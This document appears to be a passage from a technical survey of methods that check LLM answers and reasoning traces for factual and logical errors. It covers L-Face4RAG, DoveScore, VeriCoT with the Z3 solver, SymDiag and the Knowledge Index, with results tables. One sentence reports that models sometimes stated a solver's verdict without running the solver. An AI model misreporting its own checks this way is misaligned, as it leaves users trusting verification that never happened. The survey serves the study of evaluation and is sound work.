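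Xu and colleagues made the test data by having GPT-4 rewrite answers from WebCPM, a collection of Chinese questions and answers, with a separate prompt for each type of error. Untraceable content has three levels of difficulty, and at the hardest level the invented material shares a sentence with supported material. They also added a tenth category, "other logical fallacy", for which GPT-4 could insert any faulty connection. Some of the sound answers are paraphrases, so a checker that treats every change of wording as an error will misjudge them. Twelve annotators then checked the answers segment by segment. The finished set has 1,299 answers, of which 30.3% are sound.

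A second set contains 1,200 real answers that six language models wrote to the same 200 questions. The annotators found 441 of them faulty. Among the faulty answers, 73.8% had untraceable content, 28.3% had a knowledge error and only 7.0%, or about 30 answers, had a logical fallacy. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers had several kinds of fault.

Annotators may overlook reasoning errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) re-annotated RAGTruth, a collection of answers with the hallucinated passages marked, and added 3,540 passages that the original labels had missed. About 25% were numerical or logical inconsistencies, and 18% were inferences stated as fact. Not all of the first group are reasoning errors, because it includes simple misreadings, such as turning 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew) into "100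 passengers and 5 crew".

### Keeping the connections and checking twice

Xu and colleagues also built a checker, L-Face4RAG, which uses GPT-4 at every stage. They prompt GPT-4 to separate sentences only when they have no strong connection in meaning or logic, so the clinic answer would stay in one piece. GPT-4 must also replace pronouns with the names they stand for and keep the original sentence structure as far as possible.

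GPT-4 then checks each segment in two stages:

1. For the facts, it lists the pieces of information in the segment, finds the matching part of the source for each one, and compares them.
2. For the logic, it finds the relevant part of the source and identifies the connections in both texts, such as cause or condition. It works out which part of the sentence has which role (cause or effect, for example) and compares the two structures.

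An answer passes only if every segment passes both stages. The clinic answer would pass the first stage because the retrieved text supports both the longer hours and the rise in attendance. It would fail the second because, in the answer, attendance rose because of the longer hours, while in the retrieved text the rise followed a new bus route.

The table gives the percentage of answers in the synthetic set that each checker judged correctly. FActScore, RAGAS and RefChecker all split an answer into parts but don't check its logic separately. FActScore and RAGAS ran on GPT-4 here. The last two columns show L-Face4RAG without its logic stage, and with that stage but with answers split in the conventional way.

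| Answers | FActScore | RAGAS | RefChecker | L-Face4RAG | No logic stage | Conventional splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 33.5 | 73.6 | 76.1 | 96.2 | 97.5 | 91.6 |
| Untraceable content | 94.0 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 90.5 |
| Contradiction | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Entity inversion | 96.3 | 79.0 | 87.7 | 98.8 | 97.5 | 74.1 |
| Conflation | 68.3 | 52.4 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 66.7 | 41.3 |
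| Conceptual substitution | 97.1 | 90.0 | 92.9 | 98.6 | 94.3 | 90.0 |
| Overgeneralisation | 87.5 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 90.2 | 83.9 | 42.9 |
| Causal confusion | 60.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 92.9 | 35.7 | 32.1 |
| Conditions confused | 72.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 80.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| False inclusion | 51.2 | 53.7 | 36.6 | 51.2 | 29.3 | 31.7 |
| Other logical fallacy | 88.4 | 72.1 | 67.4 | 90.7 | 65.1 | 44.2 |
| All answers | 71.8 | 76.4 | 78.5 | 93.4 | 89.0 | 76.4 |

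FActScore flagged 66.5% of sound answers, more than the 60.7% it flagged among those with a causal confusion, so its seemingly reasonable results on logical fallacies are weak evidence that it can detect them. RAGAS and RefChecker had fewer false alarms but missed around half of the errors in several logical categories. L-Face4RAG did far better on causal confusion, although, judging from the percentages, there were only 28 such answers. It missed about half of the false inclusions.

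### What the logic stage adds

When the percentages are converted to counts, the logic stage caught 62 more of the 905 faulty answers in the synthetic set and raised five more false alarms among the 394 sound ones. Of those 62, 51 had logical fallacies. This is a very good tradeoff, but logical fallacies make up 30% of the faulty answers in the synthetic set and only 7% of those in the real one.

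On the real answers, the logic stage caught 23 more of the 441 faulty ones and wrongly flagged eight more of the 759 sound ones. Overall accuracy rose from 86.5% to 87.75%. The 23 probably didn't all contain logical fallacies, since only about 30 of the real answers did. On the synthetic set, the stage raised the share of logical fallacies caught by 19 percentage points, and the same rise here would account for about six of the 23. Most of the others were probably factual errors that the first stage had missed. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking the answer a second time, regardless of what the second check is meant to look for.

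How the checker splits the answer matters even more than whether it has a logic stage. On the synthetic set, the full checker caught 83% of logical fallacies, compared with 64% without the logic stage and 39% with conventional splitting. If splitting removes the connection between statements, the logic stage can't check it. Conventional splitting also increased false alarms, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it introduces errors.

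The detailed instructions matter too. When GPT-4 judged answers without working through the steps, L-Face4RAG accepted only 51% of sound synthetic answers and 56% of sound real ones.

These results are somewhat biased towards L-Face4RAG, because its designers also chose the error types, and GPT-4 both wrote the synthetic errors and looked for them. But L-Face4RAG was also the most accurate on the real answers, at 87.75%, compared with 72.9% for RAGAS and 54.7% for FActScore. A checker that passed every answer would have scored 63.3%. Across seven English test sets, L-Face4RAG's average accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 78.4% for the next best method.

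### True statements in a false account

Language models sometimes combine true statements misleadingly without anyone asking them to. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names that each belong to several people in Wikipedia, retrieved passages about those people, and had models write biographies. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth date of a swimmer with the death date of an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, so its FActScore is 100%, even though it describes a man who never existed.

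Chiang and Lee's correction, D-FActScore, groups all the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and checks every claim against that page alone. The grouping restores the link between claims about the same subject, which was lost when the answer was split. When people did the grouping and checking, two of the three models scored 8–16% lower than under FActScore.

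Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested a different connection, the order of events. Their test set, MontageLie, contains 1,303 accurate summaries of television transcripts and literary texts, and deliberately misleading versions of each. GPT-4o mini broke each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. GPT-4o mini then wrote a new text one event at a time, with instructions to present each event as happening after those already in the text. In the paper's example, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so it appears to provoke the violence.

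The shuffle degree is the number of pairs of events in the wrong order divided by the total number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n events. Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives a degree of 0.1, which is in the hardest of four bands, 0.05–0.15. In the easiest band, 0.80–0.90, the order is almost reversed. MontageLie also has paraphrases that use devices such as flashback, which change the order of telling without changing when things happened, so a detector can't succeed just by comparing sentence order.

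Zheng and colleagues proposed a joint check of facts and order called DoveScore. A language model separates claims about events from descriptive claims, whose order doesn't matter, and checks both kinds against the source. It then arranges the supported events twice, once in the source's order and once in the order the summary implies. The formula is

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

where E and D are the shares of event claims and descriptive claims that the source supports, O is 1 minus the shuffle degree, and α is the proportion of claims that are about events. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so guessing would score 50.

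| Detector | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore (sentence by sentence) | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore does no better than guessing, even when the order is almost reversed. With the same language model, DoveScore scores about 15 points higher than FActScore. But it scores only one point higher than that model given both texts whole, and slightly lower in the hardest band. So the order check mostly recovers the accuracy lost by splitting the text into claims. DoveScore can also show which claim or ordering is wrong, but only if the user looks at its components, because the combined score, like HalluScore, doesn't show the cause.

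Even a perfect check of this kind would miss some misleading accounts. If the clinic answer were "The clinic extended its opening hours. Attendance rose," many readers would assume that the first event caused the second, though nothing in the text is false. *SoK* treats this as a limit on formal methods, since readers can infer more than the text states.

### Newer models and partial repairs

The language models in these tests are now old, but later ones have the same weakness. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, wrote false scientific claims in which the evidence supports the most prominent statement and the error is elsewhere, for instance in how two sentences of a clinical trial report relate to each other. GPT-5.4 rejected 94.1% of ordinary false claims about trials and 88.7% of these partly supported ones. Gemini 3.0 Flash's rejection rate fell from 86.6% to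 73.9% on trials, and from 87.3% to 60.6% on charts.

Liu and colleagues then gave the models a list of the relevant individual facts, which made no consistent difference. Explaining how the facts combine did improve accuracy, so the models evidently had the facts but failed to combine them. Prompting Gemini to list the parts of a claim and check each one made it reject more of the difficult false claims, but also more true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strict without special prompting. On charts, it rejected 83.1% of the difficult false claims and 47.4% of the true ones.

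Other researchers try to keep the connections while still splitting claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts the model to list causal, temporal and comparative relations before splitting a claim. *TriQua* (2026) attaches qualifiers to the basic fact they modify, so that a checker judges them together. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) leaves the pieces as they are but rechecks the retrieved evidence against the full claim. This recheck doesn't help when a passage supports the claim on its own but the surrounding context undermines it.

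### Support in the source and truth in the world

All these checkers depend on the retrieved text, so if a page gives the wrong date and the answer repeats it, the answer passes. Oukelmoun and colleagues warn that HallDetect measures whether an answer is consistent with the supplied document, not whether it is true. They say this of a "high" score, although by their formula a high score means hallucination. As in REVEAL, true statements that the retrieved text omits also count as errors, so the 73.8% for Face4RAG's largest class does not measure how often answers are false.

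The same limit applies to L-Face4RAG's logic stage, which tests whether an answer reproduces the source's reasoning, even if that reasoning is invalid. If a retrieved page argued that whales have lungs and are therefore mammals, an answer that copied the argument would pass both stages, because its facts and structure would match the source. An answer that drew its own valid conclusion from the page might fail, because the page would not contain that connection.

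## Testing reasoning with a logic solver and premises with a source check

A logic solver is a program that works out whether a set of formal statements can all be true together. It can catch an invalid argument even if the answer copied the argument from a retrieved page, because it tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But the argument has to be in a formal language such as first-order logic, which has symbols for things, their properties and relations, and words such as "not", "if", "every" and "some".

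*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriCoT, a system that combines the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the logic solver Z3. The language model translates each step of a reasoning trace into first-order logic, and Z3 tests the resulting formula against the earlier ones. Z3 cannot test whether a formula is true of the world, so a separate procedure has to check the premises.

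### How VeriCoT checks a step

Z3 answers two questions about each step:

1. Can the new formula be true together with the earlier ones? If not, the step contradicts them.
2. Can the new formula be false while the earlier ones are true? If not, the earlier formulas entail the step.

If the earlier formulas neither prove nor disprove the step, the language model looks for premises that would support it in the question, in any accompanying documents, or in common knowledge. VeriCoT translates these premises into formulas too and discards any that contradict the formulas it already has. Z3 then tests whether the step follows from the earlier formulas and the remaining premises.

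In Feng and colleagues' example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step in the trace is that he is at most 18 that year. No premise so far connects ages with birth years, so the language model adds one from common knowledge, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The next step is that children of 18 or under who live with a parent qualify. This follows from a broader rule in the document, which covers everyone under 21. The last step, that Charlie qualifies, needs no new premise.

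A step can fail in three ways. It is a "contradiction" if it conflicts with the earlier formulas, "ungrounded" if the language model finds no premises that would make it follow, and "untranslatable" if the language model can't express it in the logic that VeriCoT supports.

These labels don't match the distinction between factual and reasoning errors. "Ungrounded" covers both a fact without support and an inference that doesn't follow, so a user would also need to know which of the two the step was meant to be, as REVEAL's annotators record. The label can also depend on which premises VeriCoT has extracted so far. In one trace about animals, a step says that the mouse eating the tiger is the only case of one animal eating another. The source also says that the rabbit eats the dog, but VeriCoT hadn't extracted that sentence, so it called the step ungrounded. (Feng and colleagues say that "at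 most 15" would be a contradiction in Charlie's case. By their own definitions it would be ungrounded, because the premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and someone aged 15 or less is within it.)

VeriCoT continues checking after a step fails. It adds an ungrounded step to the established formulas so that later steps can build on it, but it leaves out contradictory and untranslatable steps. A later step that relies on an omitted step may therefore fail even if its own inference is valid.

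### Two faulty arguments worked through

Suppose a model answers the whale question from an encyclopedia entry that says every mammal has lungs and that whales live in the sea and have lungs. The table shows what Z3 would find for two of the earlier answers before the language model adds any premises.

| Answer | Step | Formula | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 1. Every animal that lives in the sea is a mammal. | ∀x (Sea(x) → Mammal(x)) | open |
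| | 2. Whales live in the sea. | ∀x (Whale(x) → Sea(x)) | open |
| | 3. So whales are mammals. | ∀x (Whale(x) → Mammal(x)) | entailed |
| Invalid inference | 1. Every mammal has lungs. | ∀x (Mammal(x) → Lungs(x)) | open |
| | 2. Whales have lungs. | ∀x (Whale(x) → Lungs(x)) | open |
| | 3. So whales are mammals. | ∀x (Whale(x) → Mammal(x)) | open |

In the false-premise answer, the conclusion follows, so Z3 finds no error in the inference. The entry supports step 2 but not step 1. If the language model finds no support for step 1 elsewhere, VeriCoT reports it as ungrounded. But the language model might supply that false sentence as a premise, labeled common knowledge. Z3 would then accept step 1, because every statement entails itself, and only the premise check could catch the error.

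In the lungs answer, the entry supports the first two steps, and the third stays open. What happens next depends on the language model:

- If it finds no premise that closes the gap, VeriCoT reports the step as ungrounded.
- If it supplies "Every animal with lungs is a mammal", the conclusion follows. The reasoning error has become a false premise, which the premise check should reject.
- If it supplies "Whales are mammals" as common knowledge, the conclusion follows from a true premise, and the whole trace passes.

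The published algorithm does not rule out the third outcome. In Charlie's case, the premise for the first step is identical to the step. So VeriCoT, like a fact-checker, can miss an invalid inference whose conclusion is true. A user who read the list of added premises would at least see the conclusion among them.

### Checking the premises

A language model judge checks the added premises in their ordinary wording. If a premise is supposed to come from a document, the judge decides whether the document supports it. If the premise is supposed to be common knowledge, the judge decides whether it is acceptable in context.

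Across three datasets, the judge approved 87–96% of the premises from documents and 84–93% of those from common knowledge. It rated only 77–81% of the common-knowledge premises as necessary for the step they supported. Feng and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with the judge.

The judge is also more likely to reject at least one premise when a trace needs more of them. On tax-law questions, it approved 93.5% of document premises and 83.9% of common-knowledge premises. If a trace needed three document premises and two common-knowledge premises, and the verdicts were independent, the judge would approve all five only 58% of the time.

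The judge is optional in VeriCoT. The main results don't appear to depend on it, because the versions with and without it start from the same pass rates. A "valid" verdict therefore means that every step follows from the premises, some of which may be false.

### What a "valid" verdict predicts

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three datasets. ProofWriter contains small artificial sets of facts and rules, BioASQ pairs biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA contains questions about US tax law. The figures are percentages, and the column for rejected traces can be calculated from the others.

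| Dataset | Questions | Traces validated | Correct answers, validated | Correct answers, rejected | Correct answers, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2 | 94.1 | 61 | 75.8 |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80 | 81.4 |
| SARA | 367 | 15.2 | 87.0 | 79 | 80.0 |

On ProofWriter, a valid verdict from VeriCoT is good evidence that the answer is correct, but on BioASQ it is hardly any evidence. VeriCoT validated about 86 BioASQ traces, and about 72 of them had correct answers, compared with the 70 expected from choosing traces at random. The difference on SARA is larger, but it is based on only 56 validated traces.

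Rejection is an even weaker signal. VeriCoT detects wrong answers with a balanced accuracy of 72% on ProofWriter, but only 52% on BioASQ and 53% on SARA, which is barely better than guessing. On SARA, it rejected 90% of the traces with wrong answers, but also 84% of those with right ones. Some of the traces with right answers surely deserved rejection, since a trace can reach the right answer through a faulty step. Feng and colleagues didn't compare the verdicts with human labels for the steps, so we can't tell from their results how many did.

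Adding premises greatly raises the pass rate. Without this step, only 3.3% of traces passed on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA, because the models rarely wrote down everything their arguments needed. Even with added premises, "ungrounded" was the most common reason for failure. Feng and colleagues attribute this to models making plausible but unsupported assumptions.

### Correcting and training with the verdicts

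When a trace fails, VeriCoT can return the formulas, the added premises and the reason for the failure, and prompt the model to revise its reasoning. Revision raised the share of validated traces by an average of 12.3 percentage points, using the better of two versions for each dataset. But it had almost no effect on answer accuracy, which averaged 79.1% across the three datasets before revision, 79.2% after it, and 78.4% when the feedback included the judge's verdicts on the premises.

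The revised traces may still be better arguments for the same answers. In the animal example, the revised trace no longer contained the false claim about which animals eat others, but the original answer was already right. In a tax-law example, the model passed by deleting a step that VeriCoT couldn't translate.

Feng and colleagues also used the verdicts to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on traces written by Claude. They compared training on random traces with training on traces that had passed both the solver and the premise judge. Accuracy was 1.2 points higher with the validated traces on BioASQ (79.7% against 78.5%) and 3.8 points higher on ProofWriter (51.1% against 47.3%). The ProofWriter gain is about 15 questions, and guessing randomly between "true" and "false" would score 50% on that test. Further training on pairs of traces, one that passed and one that failed, raised the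 pass rate by about four points on both datasets but changed accuracy by no more than a point.

### When the translation is wrong

Z3 tests the formulas, so its result applies to the original sentences only if the language model translated them correctly, a limit that Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the language model reversed the first step of the lungs answer and wrote ∀x (Lungs(x) → Mammal(x)), which means that everything with lungs is a mammal. The conclusion would then follow, and Z3 would validate an invalid argument without any new premise. Conversely, if the language model gave "has lungs" one name in step 1 and another in step 2, Z3 could find a gap in a valid inference. VeriCoT reduces the risk of inconsistent names by making the language model reuse existing ones where it can.

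Small language models make such mistakes often. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) had three of them translate sentences from artificial rule sets, and 66–74% of the translations were correct. On longer sentences with seven to ten predicates, only 23% were correct. A solver would have rejected 1,288 of the 3,000 translations of these longer sentences because they were malformed, but about 1,020 others were well formed and differed in meaning from the reference. Two of the models, acting as judges, rejected only 5% and 10.5% of the wrong translations.

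Stronger models also write faulty solver code. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, Claude wrote the most reliable code, but about a quarter of it had errors. Some translations added assumptions that were not in the legal text. Models also sometimes reported a solver's verdict without running the solver, so a user can't rely on a model's claim that it checked its logic with one.

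### Two encodings of the same step

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built SymDiag partly in response to this problem. It translates each trace into two programs in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. One program follows the original wording. For the other, a language model restates each step more strictly to expose hidden assumptions, then translates the restatement.

A component called the Self-Auditor compares the facts, constraints and conclusions in the two programs. Large differences suggest a translation error. It also makes small changes that the text allows, such as renaming a variable, and attributes a failure to translation if it then disappears. Only encodings that pass this audit go on to the logic check, which tests whether a step could be false while the earlier premises P and constraints C are true:

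P ∧ C ∧ ¬φ

where φ is the step's claim. If no situation satisfies this formula, the step follows. If one does, SymDiag can return it as a counterexample. For the lungs answer, the counterexample would be a world in which whales have lungs but aren't mammals. If one encoding reversed the first premise and the other didn't, their rules would differ, and the audit should catch it.

Cui and colleagues tested SymDiag on 240 hand-checked traces from eight datasets. Its F1 was 70.7, the highest of the methods they compared, and removing the Self-Auditor lowered it substantially. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how many traces were faulty, because a detector that flagged everything would score 67 if half of them were. The labels also combine factual and reasoning errors, since a trace counts as unfaithful if it has any clear defect or a wrong answer.

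Another experiment followed the traces through several rounds of feedback from the Self-Auditor. The share that passed rose from 53.4% to 81.4%, and translation errors fell from 20.1% to almost zero. But Cui and colleagues define translation errors here as syntax failures in the Prolog code. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes code that doesn't run from code that runs but misrepresents the problem, and the drop covers only the first kind. Failures of the logic checks fell only from about 21% to 18%. These figures don't show how many of these logic failures came from wrong translations, or how often the Self-Auditor was right when it attributed a failure to the reasoning.

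### How much agreement between translations proves

SymDiag uses the same language model for both translations, so if the model misreads a sentence the same way twice, comparing them won't reveal the error. In a manual audit of failures on combinatorial problems, *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that 16% came from models mistaking the problem for a familiar one and encoding that instead. A second translation by the same model might well repeat such an error.

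*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different signals detect encodings that run and return the expected verdict but aren't equivalent to a reference translation. The test set had 950 encodings, and 260 had this fault. The solver's verdict alone has an AUROC of 0.5, because it is the same for good and bad encodings by construction. A vote over five samples reached 0.863, so agreement is useful evidence but far from proof. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on examples labelled by Z3 reached 0.961.

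Translating formulas back into English works less well. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, turns a formula back into ordinary language, formalises that text again, and checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If the first translation reverses a rule, the English version will probably reverse it too, and the two formulas will match despite the error. Singh and colleagues tested back-translation on a separate set of 488 encodings and found an AUROC of only 0.578.

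Amazon's commercial service, Automated Reasoning checks, makes several translations and tests them for full logical equivalence, which is stricter than comparing lists of facts. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* reports soundness above 99% on Amazon's own benchmarks. People can also correct the translation of a policy before the service uses it, which is practical for a fixed set of company rules but not for every new reasoning trace.

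Clark and Katz avoid shared mistakes by comparing the language model's translation with those from a different kind of translator. Their program derives every reading of a sentence that a hand-written English grammar allows, and accepts the model's formula only if Z3 finds it equivalent to one of those readings. With this check, every answer the reasoning program gave was correct. But it can't answer a problem if even one premise fails the check, and it correctly answered only 25.5% of questions on ProofWriter. Without the check, it correctly answered 76.5%, but about 15% of the answers it gave were wrong. The grammar-based program also needs a separate set of translation rules for each domain, and these tests used mostly simple, artificial sentences.

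### Reasoning that resists translation

Many sentences have more than one correct translation, so translations can disagree without any of them being wrong. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read a possibly different one. Clark and Katz cite human audits that found legitimate alternatives for up to 48% of sentences in datasets made for this task. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats persistent disagreement as a sign that the original sentence needs rewording.

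Other sentences are hard to express in first-order logic even when their meaning is clear. In the tax-law example, the step that VeriCoT couldn't translate was that there "might be" implications for jurisdiction, and VeriCoT has no way to express possibility. Generalisations with exceptions become false when translated as universal statements. "Birds fly" is reasonable, but the formula for "every bird flies" is false because penguins don't fly.

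Translation into logic can also turn an approximate figure into a strict limit. In one of the BioASQ traces, a source says that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and also describes delivering large drug molecules through them. The language model added from common knowledge that all such drug molecules are heavier than 1,000 daltons, and Z3 found a contradiction. Feng and colleagues call this a subtle logical flaw in the trace. But if the source gives the limit only as a rough guide, the flaw is in the translation.

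Much everyday reasoning reaches conclusions that are only probable. If attendance at a clinic rises just after a new bus route opens, it is sensible to conclude that the route probably helped, but a solver can neither prove nor disprove this. The language model could make the conclusion follow by adding a premise such as "Attendance rises after a new bus route only if the route helped", but that premise is false. A good premise check would reject it, and a sensible inference would then count as an error. *VeryTrace* (2026) combines fixed, mechanical checks with audits by a language model judge. Such an audit could accept a probable conclusion, but it would also reintroduce the judge's own mistakes about logic.

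## Scoring knowledge and inference separately in medicine and mathematics

Many medical conclusions are only probable. For example, a tired patient with unusually small red blood cells probably lacks iron. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, score reasoning traces without testing whether any step is valid. Their Knowledge Index is the share of steps whose facts agree with reference sources. Their Information Gain measures how much each step reduces uncertainty about the final answer.

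### Computing the two scores

To find the Knowledge Index, Wu and colleagues split a trace into steps and extract the knowledge that each step relies on. They then retrieve reference material from outside sources and judge whether the extracted knowledge agrees with it:

Knowledge Index = steps whose knowledge agrees with the references ÷ steps checked

As in REVEAL, a true statement can fail this check if the retrieved material doesn't cover it.

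Wu and colleagues describe Information Gain as the gap in probability between adjacent steps. Information theory usually measures uncertainty as the negative logarithm of a probability, and on that scale the gain from step i is

gainᵢ = log₂ P(answer | question, steps 1 to i) − log₂ P(answer | question, steps 1 to i − 1)

where P is the probability that a language model gives the answer after reading the question and those steps. The unit is the bit, and a gain of one bit means that the probability has doubled.

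Suppose a tired patient has anaemia, with small red cells and low ferritin (a protein that stores iron). A model must choose the cause from iron deficiency, thalassaemia (an inherited blood disorder), vitamin B12 deficiency and kidney disease. The correct answer is iron deficiency. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Step | Knowledge | Probability of "iron deficiency" | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
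| Question only | | 0.25 | |
| 1. Small red cells are common in iron deficiency and thalassaemia. | true | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2. Thalassaemia always raises ferritin, which is low here, so this isn't thalassaemia. | false | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 3. Low ferritin means that the body's iron stores are low. | true | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 4. Red blood cells carry oxygen. | true | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Wu and colleagues illustrate their scores with a four-step trace. Three of the steps contain true knowledge, so the Knowledge Index is 75%. The average gain is 0.48 bits per step. Step 2 is false, because people with mild thalassaemia usually have normal ferritin, but it brings the model much closer to the right answer. Step 4 is true but contributes nothing. Wu and colleagues point out that accuracy alone doesn't reveal either problem.

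### What training did to each score

Wu and colleagues studied two Qwen models, a base model and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it had learned from reasoning traces written by that larger model. They trained these models with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, with reinforcement learning, in which it gets rewards for good outputs, or with both. They then tested the models on medical and mathematical questions.

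| Training | Accuracy | Information Gain | Knowledge Index (medicine only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | rose in both domains | fell in both, by 38.9% on average | rose |
| Reinforcement learning | rose in both domains | rose in both | mixed |

Another passage in the paper gives the average fall as 37.1%. Fine-tuned models were more accurate in medicine than models trained with reinforcement learning, but less accurate in mathematics. Wu and colleagues attribute the medical result to the domain knowledge that fine-tuning supplies.

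The "mixed" entry comes from comparing models trained with fine-tuning alone and models that also had reinforcement learning. For the base model, the Knowledge Index was slightly higher with reinforcement learning (64.2 against 63.4). For the distilled model, it was 2.2 points lower, at 54.3, although general performance improved a little. The distilled model's lower score is an exception to the abstract's claim that reinforcement learning improves both reasoning and knowledge.

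Accuracy alone would have hidden two of these changes. Fine-tuning raised accuracy but lowered Information Gain, and the distilled model's performance improved slightly while its Knowledge Index fell. Reinforcement learning raised both accuracy and Information Gain, so accuracy would have shown the right direction only in that case.

Wu and colleagues also correlated each score with accuracy on five medical benchmarks. The correlations varied between benchmarks, which they take as a sign that some depend more on knowledge and others more on reasoning. They did not compute a Knowledge Index for mathematics, so we can't tell from their study whether factual errors matter less there.

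### How the length of a trace affects both scores

The gains in a trace add up to the difference between its first and last values, because the terms in between cancel. In the anaemia answer the total is log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.25), or 1.93 bits, no matter how many steps the model takes. If the score for a trace is the average over its steps, which would fit Wu and colleagues' description of it as "reasoning efficiency", a model that makes the same argument in twice as many steps gets half the score. The score would fall by 38.9% if traces had about 64% more steps and were otherwise just as effective.

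Padding an answer with true but irrelevant steps raises its Knowledge Index and lowers its Information Gain. Adding four such steps to the anaemia answer would raise its index from 75% to 88% and cut its average gain to 0.24 bits. Fine-tuning in medicine also raised the Knowledge Index and lowered Information Gain. Accuracy improved, which suggests that the models learned something useful, but without comparing traces of similar length, we can't tell how much of the change in either score is due to wordiness.

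A model can also raise its Knowledge Index by leaving out incorrect statements. If it deleted step 2 of the anaemia answer, the index would be 100%. Wu and colleagues believe that reinforcement learning works partly by removing inaccurate or irrelevant knowledge from the trace. This may well improve the answer, but it doesn't mean that the model has gained medical knowledge.

### A persuasive step need not be valid

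Suppose the model had written a different second step: "Iron deficiency causes tiredness, and this patient is tired, so the cause is iron deficiency." The stated fact is true, but the inference is invalid because any kind of anaemia can cause tiredness. A language model given this sentence will probably still assign a higher probability to "iron deficiency", because a conclusion that has just been stated in a text tends to be repeated.

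If the probability rises to 0.90 after this step and ends at 0.95 as before, the average gain is still 0.48 bits, but the Knowledge Index is now 100%. Replacing a false fact with an invalid inference therefore raises the Knowledge Index and leaves the average gain unchanged. The lungs answer would score well for the same reason.

Information Gain therefore measures progress towards an answer, not formal validity. The score also depends on which answer is the target. If the target is the correct answer, a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis gets a low score, but an invalid argument for the right diagnosis can still get a high one. If the target is the model's own answer, both can score well.

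Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) chose the second target in *RECEVAL*, an earlier framework that also scores each step by its information gain, which they call informativeness. They measure it by comparing log probabilities from two fine-tuned models, one that predicts the answer from the earlier steps and one that also uses the new step. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they separately score whether the inferences are valid, which they call correctness.

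To score correctness, a program splits each step into premises and a conclusion. A natural language inference model estimates the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. A looser version measures how easily a language model can generate the conclusion from the premises, since people often leave out obvious premises. The inference model also checks whether the conclusion contradicts the question or earlier conclusions. On each measure, a trace gets the score of its worst step, so padding can't raise it. The original anaemia answer would score zero on informativeness because of step 4.

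In one example from Prasad and colleagues, the question is what keeps the Moon orbiting the Earth. The model's reasoning is "Gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes moon to orbit earth," and its answer is "Earth's gravity". They mark the inference as incorrect because the reasoning never established that the Moon orbits the Earth, even though the step leads directly to the answer.

### How well ReCEval tells errors apart

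Prasad and colleagues tested their scores on traces in which people had labelled the errors. They report Somers' D, a correlation equal to 2 × AUROC − 1, and the table gives the corresponding AUROC as a percentage. The mathematics questions are school word problems, and the reading questions require counting, comparing or calculating from a passage.

| Type of error | Mathematics, correctness | Mathematics, informativeness | Reading, correctness | Reading, informativeness |
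|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 68.5 | 63.0 | 77.0 | 75.5 |
| Logical deduction | 62.5 | 60.5 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| Redundant or irrelevant content | 70.0 | 77.5 | 60.5 | 91.5 |

Informativeness is good at finding useless content but only a little better than guessing at finding faulty deductions. Correctness is barely better than informativeness at finding faulty deductions, even though it tests entailment. Where a score has several variants, Prasad and colleagues report the one with the highest correlation for each type of error, so these figures somewhat overstate how well the scores work. The reading questions are also a poor test of connections between steps, since fewer than a fifth of their traces have more than one step.

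The correctness score did much better on errors that a program had inserted into formal chains of deduction. Its AUROC was 94.5% for hallucinated content and 94% for negated statements, but only 69.5% for swapped ones. The score detects hallucinations as well as faulty logic because an unsupported fact isn't entailed by anything, so correctness isn't purely a measure of logic.

A low gain is also weak evidence that a step is bad. Among good, human-written chains, 72.7% had a positive gain at every step, so more than a quarter had at least one step without a positive gain. Among chains with a deliberately useless step, 35–39% had a positive gain at every step.

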